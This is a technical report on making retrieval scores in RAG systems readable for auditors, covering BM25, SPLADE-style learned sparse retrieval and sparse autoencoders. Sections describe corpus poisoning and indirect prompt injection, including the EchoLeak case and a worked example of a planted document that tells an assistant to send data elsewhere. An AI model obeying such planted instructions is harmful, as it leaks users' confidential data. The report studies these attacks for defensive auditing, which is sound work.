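# Interpretable sparse representations for auditing retrieval-augmented AI systems

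## How retrieval-augmented systems fetch documents, and what an auditor needs to see

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches documents for each query, and a language model uses them to answer. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, which doesn't include last week's news or a firm's internal memos. The retriever supplies such material when someone asks a question, but anyone who can place a document where the retriever will find it can influence the answer.

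Most retrievers rely at least partly on dense vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, nearly all nonzero, with no assigned meanings. Retrievers can find good documents with these vectors, but there is almost no readable record of why they chose them. In a sparse representation, nearly all entries are zero, and if it is interpretable, each nonzero entry stands for a word or a named concept. An auditor who could read those entries might see why a document reached the model, and might notice a document that an attacker had planted. Engineers can get such a representation by training the retriever to produce weighted vocabulary terms (learned sparse retrieval) or by extracting named features from an existing dense model (dictionary methods).

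### From query to answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the retrieval pipeline with the question "What year was the premiere of The Magic Flute?" Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the collection into passages, or chunks, of perhaps 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector, processes each chunk once, and the system stores the vectors. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever compares this vector with the stored ones and returns the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is a small number such as five. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each chunk together and reorders the list. The system then puts the selected chunks and the question into a prompt, and the language model answers "1791",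 ideally with a pointer to the page that supplied the date.

Because the retriever ranks chunks, a long document enters the competition many times over, once for each piece.

In a dense retriever the score is usually a dot product. The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products:

score(q, d) = z₁(q)·z₁(d) + z₂(q)·z₂(d) + … + zₙ(q)·zₙ(d)

Computing this score for every chunk in a large collection is slow, so systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors without checking every one in the collection. For a model with 768 dimensions, an auditor could print all 768 products and confirm that they add up to the score, but would not learn why the chunk matched the query, since nobody knows what each dimension stands for.

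Tracing the score back to words is difficult. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out that a similarity score depends on the interaction of two texts, so an explanation has to assign credit to pairs of words, one from each text. One method they review guarantees that the credits sum to the score, but only after its users train the model further. The version for unmodified models is an approximation.

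### Word matching and BM25

Older retrievers match words, and their scores are readable from the start. They rest on the inverted index, a table that lists, for each term, the documents containing it and how often. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with four tiny documents:

- Document 1: "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?"
- Document 2: "Sweet sorrow"
- Document 3: "How sweet is love?"
- Document 4: "Nurse!"

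For the query "sweet love", the system looks up two lists. The list for "love" contains Documents 1 and 3, and the list for "sweet" contains Documents 1, 2 and 3. Document 4 is on neither list, so the system doesn't need to score it.

The standard scoring rule is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and still serves as the usual baseline:

score(q, d) = Σ log(N / df) · tf / (k · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg) + tf)

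The sum runs over the terms of the query. N is the number of documents in the collection, df is the number that contain the term, tf is the number of times the term occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length. The constants k and b are settings, typically 1.2 to 2 for k and 0.75 for b. This k is unrelated to the k in "top k". *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) gives a common variant with an extra factor of k + 1 in the numerator, which doesn't change the ranking because it is the same for every term and document.

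The logarithm gives rare terms more weight. Across Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and has a weight of 1.57; "fool" occurs in 36 and has a weight of 0.012; "sweet" occurs in all of them and has a weight of 0. The fraction after the logarithm rises with each repetition of a term, but by less each time, which limits the benefit of repeating a keyword a hundred times. The part of the formula containing b lowers the scores of long documents, because they contain more words of every kind.

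With k at 1.2, b at 0.75 and base-10 logarithms, Document 1 scores 0.1846 for "sweet love", with 0.0692 from "sweet" and 0.1154 from "love". "Love" adds more even though it occurs once and "sweet" occurs twice, because fewer documents contain "love". Document 3 follows with 0.1633 and Document 2 with 0.0639. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see how much each word contributes to a score.

BM25 only matches words that appear in both the query and the document, so a question about "physicians" misses a page that mentions only "doctors". Dense retrieval largely fixes this problem, known as vocabulary mismatch. Many systems now combine the two methods, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG security, describes this hybrid retrieval as the mainstream approach.

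### Planted documents

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in the collection so that the retriever fetches them and they mislead the system. The attacker doesn't need access to the language model, only a way to add text, such as a wiki edit, a web page or an email. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted document must be similar enough to the target query to reach the top k, and once in the prompt it must push the model towards the answer the attacker wants.

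A planted document may state a falsehood. In indirect prompt injection, it instead contains instructions that the language model may follow as if they came from the user. Attackers often deliver these instructions by poisoning the collection, so poisoning and indirect prompt injection overlap.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, split such a document into a "trigger fragment", which gets it retrieved, and an "attack fragment", which does the harm. These are called the trigger text and the payload below. The trigger text is needed because a payload alone seldom resembles anything a user would ask. An order to disclose a password is a poor match for "How do I submit my travel reimbursement?", so harmless documents about travel will outrank it. When the payload is a planted falsehood, the same text can serve both purposes. A fluent false sentence about the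 premiere of The Magic Flute, for example, would match questions about the premiere and also supply the wrong answer.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, showed the pattern in a commercial product. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email from outside an organisation could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's mail and files, to leak confidential data without the worker clicking on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a long email whose sections were written as guides to different workplace topics, from onboarding to leave of absence. These sections were the trigger text, and their variety made it more likely that some chunk would match the worker's next question. The payload instructed the assistant to find the most sensitive information in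 its context and pass it on. It was worded as a note to a human colleague, and Microsoft's filter for injected prompts did not block it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the private report to Microsoft to January 2025, the fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Copilot's retrieval engine is not public, so Ravia had to guess how it ranked the email, and outsiders cannot say what a readable version of its scores would have looked like. The email also included a request never to mention it, and Copilot's answer gave no hint of where the instructions came from, so a log of retrieved chunks would be a better place to look for their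 source than the answer.

### The auditor's three questions

Suppose an auditor has such a log and finds an odd document in it. There are three things to ask:

1. Which parts of the document earned its rank?
2. Would it have ranked without them?
3. Is it false or malicious?

A list of contributions, like the one for "sweet love", shows which parts of a document produced its rank. Finding out whether the document would have ranked without them takes an experiment. If someone deletes "love" from Document 1 and runs BM25 again, the document drops from first place to second. Its new score is 0.0739, slightly more than the 0.0692 that "sweet" contributed before, because the document is now shorter. So even in this transparent case, subtracting a word's contribution does not quite predict the effect of removing the word. Rank also depends on the other documents' scores, so a document can lose most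 of its score and keep its place if the documents below it still score lower.

A complete account of the retriever's scores would answer both of these questions, but it may not show whether the document is false or malicious. Jurafsky and Martin explain that sparse and dense retrieval both use similarity to the query as an estimate of relevance, and a false document can still be relevant. For example, changing 1791 to 1789 in a passage on The Magic Flute doesn't change its BM25 score, because the question contains no year. Dense models do not obviously help. Opitz and colleagues cite experiments in which most retrieval models performed at or below chance when ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

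A representation can record properties of a text that have little to do with its rank. A feature that responds to commands, or to the strange wording of an optimised trigger, could therefore be a warning sign. Detection experiments would have to test this, because an accurate explanation of the ranking doesn't necessarily reveal an attack. In a case like EchoLeak, the explanation "fetched because it discusses leave of absence" could be entirely accurate and still omit the payload.

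### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the ranking. For a retriever, this requires exact decomposition, which means that the displayed contributions add up to the score that ranked the document, and label accuracy, which is the degree to which each contribution's name describes what activates it. The 768 products that sum to a dense score decompose it exactly but have no labels. A well-named set of topics that accounts for only part of the score lacks exact decomposition, and the missing part may be what lifted the document into the top k. BM25 has both properties, provided the auditor reads a term such as "love" as a string of letters rather than as the idea.

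Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They consider a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will believe it. Showing that users do better work with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

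Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. One alternative is the erasure test, which removes the parts that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. An auditor can use it to check how a document would rank without those parts. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the test equally to models described as interpretable by design, since they consider that claim unproven until tested. Their warning applies directly to learned sparse retrieval. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey, found that researchers who propose interpretable-by-design models are often vague about how far the interpretability extends. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful and ask for a measure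 of how faithful it is. This report likewise treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

RAG researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the model's answer doesn't contradict the retrieved text. Faithfulness in this sense is not evidence of why a document ranked where it did. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system with no retrieved text scored 0.978 on this measure, higher than every system that had retrieved text, because there was nothing for its answers to contradict.

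### Measures

Three measures describe how well a retriever finds relevant documents, and all run from 0 to 1. Recall at k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first k results. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if the top ten contain none. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) divides the relevance grade of each document in the top ten by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the highest total any ordering could achieve. If a query's only relevant document comes third, recall at 10 is 1, the reciprocal rank is 0.33 and nDCG@10 is 0.5.

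Recall and nDCG can move in opposite directions. *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (2026) reports a comparison in which adding further formulations of the query raised recall from 0.448 to 0.519 but lowered nDCG@10 from 0.231 to 0.228. The retriever found more of the relevant passages but ranked its top results slightly worse. Such measures also depend on which documents people have judged for relevance. SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, has 5,183 documents and 300 test queries but only 339 positive judgments, as *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) notes. A retriever gets no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody labelled, so small differences between retrievers' scores are somewhat unreliable.

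Attack experiments also use recall at k, but with the planted document as the target, so a higher value means the attack is better at getting that document retrieved. Attack success rate measures the effect on the answer. Chang and colleagues calculate it as the share of queries for which the system produces the attacker's chosen output when the planted document is in the collection, excluding queries for which it produces that output without the document.

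The corresponding error measure for detectors is the false positive rate, the share of harmless documents they flag. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a collection of a million harmless chunks, and the auditor may be looking for a single email.

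## Learned sparse retrieval: scores built from vocabulary terms

Learned sparse retrieval keeps BM25's inverted index and its readable sum, but a neural network sets the weight of each term and can add terms that the text doesn't contain. The representations are vocabulary-aligned: each dimension is a token from the model's vocabulary, so it already has a name. Nardini (2025), in *Learned Sparse Representations of Text*, says this grounding in the vocabulary gives "interpretability by design". Jacovi and Goldberg consider claims of this kind unproven until someone tests them. Part of Nardini's claim follows from the arithmetic of the score, but the rest depends on how the network arrives at its weights.

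### From DeepCT to SPLADE

BM25 estimates a term's importance to a passage largely by counting its occurrences. In a passage of two or three sentences, most words occur once, so the counts are nearly useless. Dai and Callan (2019) introduced DeepCT in *Context-Aware Sentence/Passage Term Importance Estimation For First Stage Retrieval*. DeepCT replaced the counts with weights that the language model BERT estimated from each word's context, and stored them in an ordinary inverted index. It could only weight words already in the passage, so it did not solve vocabulary mismatch.

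Another method, doc2query, added the missing words. A text generator produced questions that the passage might answer, and the system appended them to the passage before indexing it. Words added this way are called expansion terms. DeepImpact (2021) combined doc2query's expansion with learned weights. Lin and Ma did the same with uniCOIL in *A Few Brief Notes on DeepImpact, COIL, and a Conceptual Framework* (2021). They treat expansion and term weighting as the two components of any learned sparse representation. DeepImpact and uniCOIL used a separate model for each component. *A Dense Representation Framework for Lexical and Semantic Matching* (2022) points out that this made both training and indexing more computationally intensive.

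SparTerm (2020) used BERT to weight every token in the vocabulary, whether or not it occurred in the text. A separate gate, trained first and then frozen, switched most tokens off. *SPLADE* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2021) removed the gate and trained expansion, weighting and sparsity together. Most current systems descend from this model, whose name stands for "sparse lexical and expansion". Two months later, *SPLADE v2* (Formal, Piwowarski and colleagues, 2021) changed how the model combines evidence from different parts of a text.

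### How SPLADE turns a text into weighted terms

BERT learned language by predicting missing tokens from the rest of the text. Its masked-language-model head makes these predictions by giving every token in the vocabulary a score at every position in the text. SPLADE applies the same head to a text with no missing tokens. At the word "password", the head might give a high score to "password" itself and lower ones to "login" and "account".

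The calculation has four steps. BERT first splits the text into tokens and computes a vector hᵢ for each position i, which reflects the surrounding text as well as the token there. The head then scores each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary:

sᵢⱼ = transform(hᵢ) · Eⱼ + bⱼ

Here Eⱼ is BERT's own vector for vocabulary token j, bⱼ is a constant for that token, and "transform" is a small trained layer.

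Next, SPLADE sets negative scores to zero, an operation called ReLU, then adds 1 and takes the logarithm: log(1 + ReLU(sᵢⱼ)). A score of −3 becomes 0, a score of 10 becomes 2.40 and a score of 20 becomes 3.04. Doubling a high score therefore adds little, which stops a few terms from dominating, much as BM25 limits how much repeating a term raises a document's score.

Each vocabulary token now has one value per position. Max pooling keeps the largest:

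wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(sᵢⱼ))

The first SPLADE added the values up instead. Formal and colleagues switched to the maximum in the revised model because it retrieved better.

The model treats the query in the same way, and the dot product ranks the documents:

score(q, d) = Σⱼ wⱼ(q) · wⱼ(d)

Formal and colleagues show the result for a short, repetitive web passage about exercises for bow legs. The first SPLADE model gave "bow" a weight of 2.56, "alignment" 1.88 and "legs" 1.18, and gave no weight to words such as "you" and "may". It added "leg" at 1.62, "treatment" at 0.35 and, less helpfully, "arrow" at 0.7. Across 10,000 documents, the same model dropped an average of 20 terms per document and added 32.

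*SPLADE v2* also describes SPLADE-doc, a version that expands only the documents. Its score is the sum of the document's weights for the tokens the user typed. The network doesn't have to run when a query arrives, and an auditor has to account for only one set of learned weights.

### What the training rewards

Nobody tells SPLADE which terms a text ought to have. Training examples consist of a query, a relevant document d⁺ and several irrelevant documents d⁻, some of which BM25 ranks highly and which are therefore hard to reject. The ranking loss is

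L_rank = −log [ exp(score(q, d⁺)) / (exp(score(q, d⁺)) + Σ exp(score(q, d⁻))) ]

and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. If the relevant document scores 8.25 and a single irrelevant one scores 6.93, the loss is 0.24. With the scores the other way round it is 1.56. The network can reduce the loss with any set of terms that separates the two documents.

Many later versions also learn from a teacher, a slower model that processes the query and document together. Qiao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Decoder Architectures for Learned Sparse Retrieval*, use a common form of this training, the Margin-MSE loss. For each example it takes the gap between the relevant and the irrelevant document's scores, subtracts the teacher's gap and squares the difference:

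L_margin = average of [ (score(q, d⁺) − score(q, d⁻)) − (teacher(q, d⁺) − teacher(q, d⁻)) ]²

This loss, too, depends only on total scores.

A ranking loss alone could leave thousands of terms active, so the designers add a penalty. There are two common choices, each computed over a batch of N texts:

L1 = (1/N) Σₙ Σⱼ wⱼ(dₙ)

FLOPS = Σⱼ [ (1/N) Σₙ wⱼ(dₙ) ]²

L1 adds up the weights in each text and averages the totals, so it penalizes total weight regardless of which terms carry it. FLOPS averages each term's weight across the batch, squares each average, and adds up the squares, so the penalty is higher when many texts share a term. Suppose a batch contains two documents, each with one term of weight 1. If the term is "the" in both, FLOPS is 1. If it is "password" in one and "opera" in the other, FLOPS is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. L1 is 1 in both cases.

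FLOPS takes its name from floating-point operations, because it approximates the work of scoring a document. When a term is active in half the collection, its list in the inverted index is enormous, and every query containing the term has to go through it. The full objective is

L = L_rank + λ_q · penalty(queries) + λ_d · penalty(documents)

where the settings λ_q and λ_d control how sparse queries and documents become. With two settings, designers can press harder on queries, whose length has a large effect on search time.

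Neither penalty depends on whether a term's meaning fits the text, so a model can give high weights to expansion terms that seem unrelated to the text. The literature calls these "wacky weights".

### The score as an exact sum

Exact decomposition follows directly from the dot product. Define the contribution of term j as

cⱼ = wⱼ(q) · wⱼ(d)

The score is the sum of cⱼ over the vocabulary. A term missing from either vector contributes zero, so the contributions of the shared terms add up exactly to the score. The unlabelled products of a dense score also add up exactly, but some are usually negative, so large ones can cancel each other out. SPLADE's weights are never negative, so every shared term raises the score, and removing an entry from a vector can never increase it.

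Suppose an employee asks how to reset a password. Document A is the company's help page. Document B is a planted document. Most of it imitates a help page, but it also contains an instruction for the assistant to transfer data elsewhere.

| Term | Query weight | Weight in A | Contribution to A | Weight in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| password | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.9 | 3.99 |
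| reset | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.88 | 1.9 | 3.42 |
| account | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| login | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **6.93** | | **8.25** |

The planted document, B, wins by 1.32, which is the sum of the term differences in the table. B gains 0.84 on "password", 0.54 on "reset" and 0.84 on "login", and loses 0.90 on "account".

"Transfer" comes from the payload. It has a weight of 1.4 in B but none in the query, so it adds nothing to the score and would not appear in a list of the terms that produced the rank. An auditor would find it only by reading the document's own vector. It would be a reason to open the document but not proof of an attack, since a harmless page about transferring an account to a new phone could have the same entry. The penalties could also have removed the term from the vector.

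In *Self-Improving Sparse Retrieval Through Heuristic Representation Refinement and Representation-Focused Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a term's contribution by the total score to get its share. They use these shares to remove weak terms from queries and then train on the cleaned queries, but the same calculation works for an audit. In Document B, "password" accounts for 48% of the score, "reset" for 41% and "login" for 10%.

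The sum is exact only for the vectors the search engine used. Operators often shorten the vectors to save time, for example by keeping the 64 largest entries in each query, so an auditor needs a log of the shortened vectors. If the system adds a dense score or passes the results to a reranker, the table explains only the sparse score's part in the final order.

### What the sum leaves unexplained

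The table shows that "login" added 0.84 to Document B's score, but not why the network gave the word a weight of 1.2 rather than 0.3. It also doesn't show whether "login" occurs in the document, which is easy to check by searching the text. If the word is absent, it is an expansion term that the network produced from a combination of other words. Those might be "password" and "sign in", or strange text that an attacker optimised to produce "login".

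The term weights may not make sense even when the score is an exact sum of term contributions. Li and colleagues give the example of a sparse model that, for the query "Why love The Big Apple?", assigns "apple" a weight of 1.3, "food" 0.8 and "steve" 0.6, but gives "new" and "york" no weight. They call this representation hallucination and attribute it mainly to training that supervises whole texts and never individual terms. An auditor could calculate the contributions of "food" and "steve" exactly even though the model's representation of the query is wrong.

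The weights can also mislead an auditor who asks whether the document would have ranked without a certain word. Setting the "login" entry to zero lowers Document B's score to 7.41, still ahead of Document A, and setting "reset" to zero lowers it to 4.83, well behind. These results are correct for the vector, but an attacker or editor changes the text, which makes the network recompute every weight. If the word "reset" were removed, a phrase such as "forgot your password" could still produce "reset" as an expansion term.

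### Tracing a weight to a position

Max pooling makes it possible to trace each weight in the vector back to the text. A weight is the largest value across all positions, so it comes from one position (ties aside), which the encoder can record. An auditor can then group the contributions to the score by position. If the word "password" in Document B produced both the "password" and "login" weights, its position accounts for 3.99 + 0.84 = 4.83 of the 8.25 points, and the position that produced "reset" accounts for the other 3.42. If the encoder also records positions in the query, the auditor can assign every part of the score to a pair of words, one from each text. This kind of explanation is hard to get from an ordinary dense model.

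Other ways of combining positions make the trace less informative. The first SPLADE summed over all positions. In the bow legs passage, "arrow" presumably came from "bow", but "bow" occurs four times, so the summed weight has no single source. Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, also trained a version that takes all its weights from one special token at the start of the text. A trace there would always lead to that token, so it would not show which word produced the weight.

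Some systems deliberately use sums. *CASPER* (2025), a retriever for scientific papers, takes the maximum for ordinary tokens but the sum for research concepts, on the grounds that a concept matters more when it comes up throughout a paper. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the maximum discards useful evidence from repeated, weaker activations. For an auditor, though, the maximum has an advantage, because an attacker can't accumulate weight just by repeating "password" a hundred times.

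Formal, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) publish traces of this kind for *SPARSEUP*, a recent SPLADE-type model. One passage is a dictionary entry about a committee responsible for the local police. The position of "police" produced the related terms "policing", "crime", "cops" and "arrest". But a closing bracket produced "meaning", "term" and "phrase", and the marker that ends the input produced "definition" and "sense". The most likely explanation is that the network recognised from the passage as a whole that it was a dictionary entry, and happened to produce terms reflecting this at the bracket.

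This can happen at any position, because BERT and its successors compute each hᵢ from the entire input. The trace correctly identifies the position where a weight emerged, but the words that caused it may be elsewhere. In Document B, the payload's "transfer" entry adds nothing to the score, but the network computed the weights for "password" and "reset" from an input that included the payload's words, which may have raised or lowered both weights.

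Deleting the word at the traced position and encoding the text again is a better test of cause, but max pooling complicates this test too. Suppose the document's weight of 1.9 for "reset" comes from one sentence, and another sentence would have given it 1.8. If nothing else changes, deleting the first mention lowers the document's score by 0.18, although the table lists a contribution of 3.42 for "reset". An auditor would have to delete both mentions to see how much the word mattered.

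### Larger models, word fragments and other languages

The original SPLADE models were small, and researchers have since built versions on large language models. These models normally process text from left to right, so the vector at each position reflects only the text up to that point. This is bad for retrieval, because SPLADE takes terms from every position and the early ones would have little context. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) describes a SPLADE model built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers therefore let every position use the whole text and trained the model briefly to fill in blanks. As a result, an auditor who traces a term to a word can no longer rule out the text after that word as an influence.

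General language training isn't enough for a large model to produce good terms. Qiao and colleagues tested Google's Flan-T5-xl without retrieval training and found that it gave high weights to fragments such as "ray", "s" and "mil". Letting it expand texts with terms they didn't contain cut its recall at 1,000 by about half.

Weights can't be compared across models either, only within the same model. In SPARSEUP, Formal and colleagues explain that adding the same constant to all of a language model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't determine where zero should be. But SPLADE counts a term as present only if its score is above zero. In some newer models, so many scores start above zero that training goes badly or fails. The remedy is to subtract a constant from the scores first, 15 for the ModernBERT model behind SPARSEUP and 56 for an older model, RoBERTa-large.

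The vocabulary causes more trouble. The BERT model used for SPLADE converts everything to lower case, whereas most newer models keep capitals and also distinguish a token that starts a word from one inside it. A single word can then have up to four entries, such as "paris" and "Paris", each with and without a preceding space. Geng and Yang (2026), in *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*, call this the vocabulary gap. Part of their evidence is that a version of BERT that keeps capitals, but otherwise splits words the same way, also does badly as a sparse retriever. Converting the input to lower case only partly fixes the problem, because a vocabulary built with capitals may have no entry for the lower-case word. "Halloween" then breaks into "hall", "ow" and "een", labels that would tell an auditor very little.

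Geng and Yang give ModernBERT the lower-case vocabulary of BERT and retrain it briefly, using less than 0.2% of the text used in its original training. SPARSEUP instead merges the variants after pooling and keeps the largest weight, which reduces about 50,000 entries to about 34,000. Because this step also takes a maximum, each weight can still be traced to a position. Geng and Yang acknowledge that merging can go too far. Even ignoring capitals makes "Polish" and "polish" one term.

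SPARSEUP also limits each position to its 12 highest-scoring terms, so no single word can produce a long list. Word fragments still cause problems. In a passage about using cleavers seeds as a coffee substitute, the tokeniser split "cle" from the plant's name, and that fragment produced the terms "Cole" and "cane". Formal and colleagues acknowledge that the representations look less clean than those of an older SPLADE model, although the new model retrieves considerably better. The lists are also long. The second version of SPARSEUP averages 180 active terms per passage on a standard web collection, and the Llama-based SPLADE keeps up to 400 per document.

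With other languages, the vocabulary becomes a limitation. A Finnish question containing "salasana" and an English page containing "password" share no token for that idea, so the model has to learn to produce one language's tokens from the other's text. It also has to use a vocabulary that was fixed before anyone considered using it for search. Formal, Louis and colleagues suspect that this is a key reason sparse retrievers have fallen behind dense ones. They replace the vocabulary with features from a sparse autoencoder. Many of these features respond to the same concept in several languages, but none comes with a name.

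## Dictionary methods: extracting named features from dense retrievers

Dictionary methods describe the vectors of an existing dense retriever in readable terms. The main one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a vector as a few active features from a large learned set. These features have no names, so someone has to label them afterwards. An earlier approach avoided this by translating dense vectors into ordinary words.

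### Projecting a dense vector onto the vocabulary

Many dense retrievers began as copies of BERT, whose masked-language-model head is the component SPLADE uses to produce its terms. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, applied the head to vectors from DPR, a widely used dense retriever. For a vector e, the head gives each vocabulary token t a probability:

P(t) = exp(vₜ · g(e)) / Σᵤ exp(vᵤ · g(e))

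Here vₜ is BERT's own vector for the token, g is a small trained layer, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An auditor can read the 20 most probable tokens.

For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the top tokens included "justices" and the answer, "nine". There was no obvious reason to expect this. The head had learned to fill in a missing token at one position, whereas a DPR vector summarises a whole text, and DPR's training had changed the encoder without adjusting the head to match. Ram and colleagues also looked at the words that questions shared with their correct passages. After retrieval training, 63% of these words were among the question's top 20 tokens and 53% were among the passage's, compared with 16% and 8% for BERT before that training.

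The lists can also help explain why a document is missing from the results. In one case, DPR failed to find the right passage about a person called Michael, and "michael" was absent from the passage's top tokens even though it was in the title. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia" and found that it correlates with retrieval failures. Other lists are hard to use because, as with a passage about the country duet "Does He Love You", the top tokens are mostly pronouns and other small words, such as "he", "you", "him" and "it".

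The main limitation for an audit is that these lists do not decompose the score. DPR ranks passages by the dot product of the two original vectors. The head passes each vector through a nonlinear layer and an exponential, so the dot product of the resulting token probabilities is a different number. The method also requires a retriever built from a model with such a head.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

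Park, Kim and Ko (2025) explain in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* why naming the individual dimensions of a dense vector is unlikely to work. Rotating all the vectors together changes their individual numbers but leaves every cosine similarity the same, so nothing in the score ties a meaning to a single dimension. Under the superposition hypothesis, a common assumption, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

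It has two parts. The encoder turns a dense vector x into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder then uses z to build an approximation of x:

z = TopK(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix W and the constants b and c are learned. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and most designs also set any negative entries to zero. Each remaining entry zⱼ is the activation of feature j. Column Dⱼ of the matrix D is that feature's direction, usually scaled to length 1. The reconstruction x̂ is the constant b plus a sum of a few feature directions, each weighted by its activation.

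Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Older SAEs have no TopK step and instead add an L1 penalty, λ Σ zⱼ, which penalises large activations. *From Tokens to Concepts* (Zong, Vast et al., 2026) explains that this penalty also weakens the activations that should remain, an effect called shrinkage bias. For example, if a vector contains one feature at strength 2 and λ is 0.5, the activation that minimises (2 − z)² + 0.5z is 1.75, so the reconstruction is too short. TopK avoids this bias by limiting the number of active features without penalising their size.

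A fixed k gives a one-line passage as many features as a dense paragraph. Park and colleagues use a variant, BatchTopK, that applies the limit across a batch of texts. With 4,096 texts and k set to 32, it keeps the 131,072 largest activations in the batch, regardless of which texts they come from. After training, a fixed activation threshold replaces this batch-wide selection.

Some features stop activating altogether, and these dead features take up space in the dictionary without describing anything. Park and colleagues add a second loss that uses features inactive for 20 training steps to help with reconstruction, so that they may become useful again.

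*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a feature's encoder weights as the direction that detects it and its decoder weights as the direction that represents it. These directions need not be the same, because there are more features than dimensions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the features' directions therefore cannot all be at right angles. The encoder must detect one feature while limiting interference from others that partly overlap with it.

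### Where the names come from

After training, a feature is only a number. To describe it, Park and colleagues give a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the 30 passages that activate the feature most strongly, along with their activation values. The model writes a description of what the passages have in common, using at most eight words.

*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) uses a more elaborate method called Neuron to Graph. It takes the 512 documents with the highest activations, removes words that don't affect the activation, and replaces the important words with likely alternatives to see which substitutes keep the activation high. A language model then summarises the resulting patterns.

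Both methods describe a feature's strong activations, but the feature may also be weakly active in thousands of texts that look nothing like the top 30. Some features also respond to more than one meaning of a word. In Kang and colleagues' study, one of the five strongest features for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees is described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The feature seems to respond to "court" in both its sporting and legal senses, so an auditor who saw only "tennis" would be misled.

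A concept may also have no feature. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features are incomplete and depend on the training data. If instructions addressed to an AI assistant are rare in that data, the SAE may not learn a separate feature for them.

### Explaining a retriever that still does the ranking

In the first of the two main uses of SAEs, the dense retriever continues to rank documents and the SAE only explains its decisions. Kang and colleagues trained theirs on vectors from BGE, a model family from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They worried that reconstruction error treats each vector separately, while retrieval depends on the positions of queries and documents relative to each other. A tiny error can reverse two documents whose scores are nearly equal. They therefore added a contrastive loss:

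L_KL = Σ P(q, d) · log [ P(q, d) / P(q̂, d̂) ]

P(q, d) is the exponential of the original score for query q and document d, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all documents being compared. P(q̂, d̂) is the same quantity for the reconstructed vectors. The loss is zero when the two sets of values match, so minimizing it favors reconstructions that preserve the documents' relative scores.

Park and colleagues did not use such a loss. They studied SimLM, a dense retriever with 768 dimensions, and gave their SAE 32 times as many features (24,576). They trained the SAE on vectors for about 8.8 million passages and 0.5 million queries from MS MARCO, a standard collection of web passages and search queries. The resulting explanation lists the most active features in the query and the document, with their descriptions and activation values.

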